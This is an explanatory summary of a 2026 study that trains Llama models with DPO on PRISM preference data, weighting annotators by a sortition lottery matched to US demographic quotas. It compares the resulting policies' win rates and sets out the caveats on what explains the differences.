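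Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tested how much the choice of annotators affects a trained policy in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. Sortition means choosing people by lottery. The data came from PRISM, whose annotators live in many countries. The researchers set quotas to match American adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. They then used a lottery over all panels of 145 that met the quotas, designed to make the lowest chance of selection for any annotator as high as possible.

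They trained Llama models with DPO on several versions of the data. One contained all 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 annotators. Another contained the same comparisons but weighted each annotator by their chance of selection. A third contained only the 5,737 comparisons from one panel drawn by the lottery, and a fourth contained comparisons from 230 annotators whom PRISM's creators had marked as a representative American sample.

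GPT-5.2 compared the policies by ranking their answers to 3,000 questions according to 75 principles that about 1,000 American adults had proposed and voted on. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the policy trained on the panel beat the one trained on everyone in 61.8% of comparisons and the one trained on PRISM's American sample in 57.6%. When everyone was weighted by their chance of selection, the resulting policy beat the unweighted one in only 52.0% of comparisons (95% interval 50.6% to 53.4%).

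The choice of people and weights changed the result, but better representation may not explain all of the panel's lead. Sana and colleagues prove that the panel and the weighted data have the same training objective on average over all the panels the lottery could draw. The gap between them must come from the particular 145 people or from how training used their data. All versions had the same number of training steps, so training went through the panel's comparisons about 20 times and the full dataset only twice. The policies ranked in the same order when the researchers shortened training for the two smaller datasets, so the extra repetition is a less likely explanation. The researchers drew only one panel, and another draw might have given a different lead.

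Besides demographics, the two versions also differed in how they treated annotators who made more comparisons. The unweighted version gave these annotators more influence, while the weighted version gave each annotator a fixed total weight. This difference alone could explain some of the weighted version's two-point advantage.

Although the panel matched demographic quotas, only 56 of its 145 members took part from the United States, and 27 from the United Kingdom. The quotas included marital status but not political views. A developer who cared more about politics, or who served another country, would set different quotas and weights and could get a different policy from the same data.
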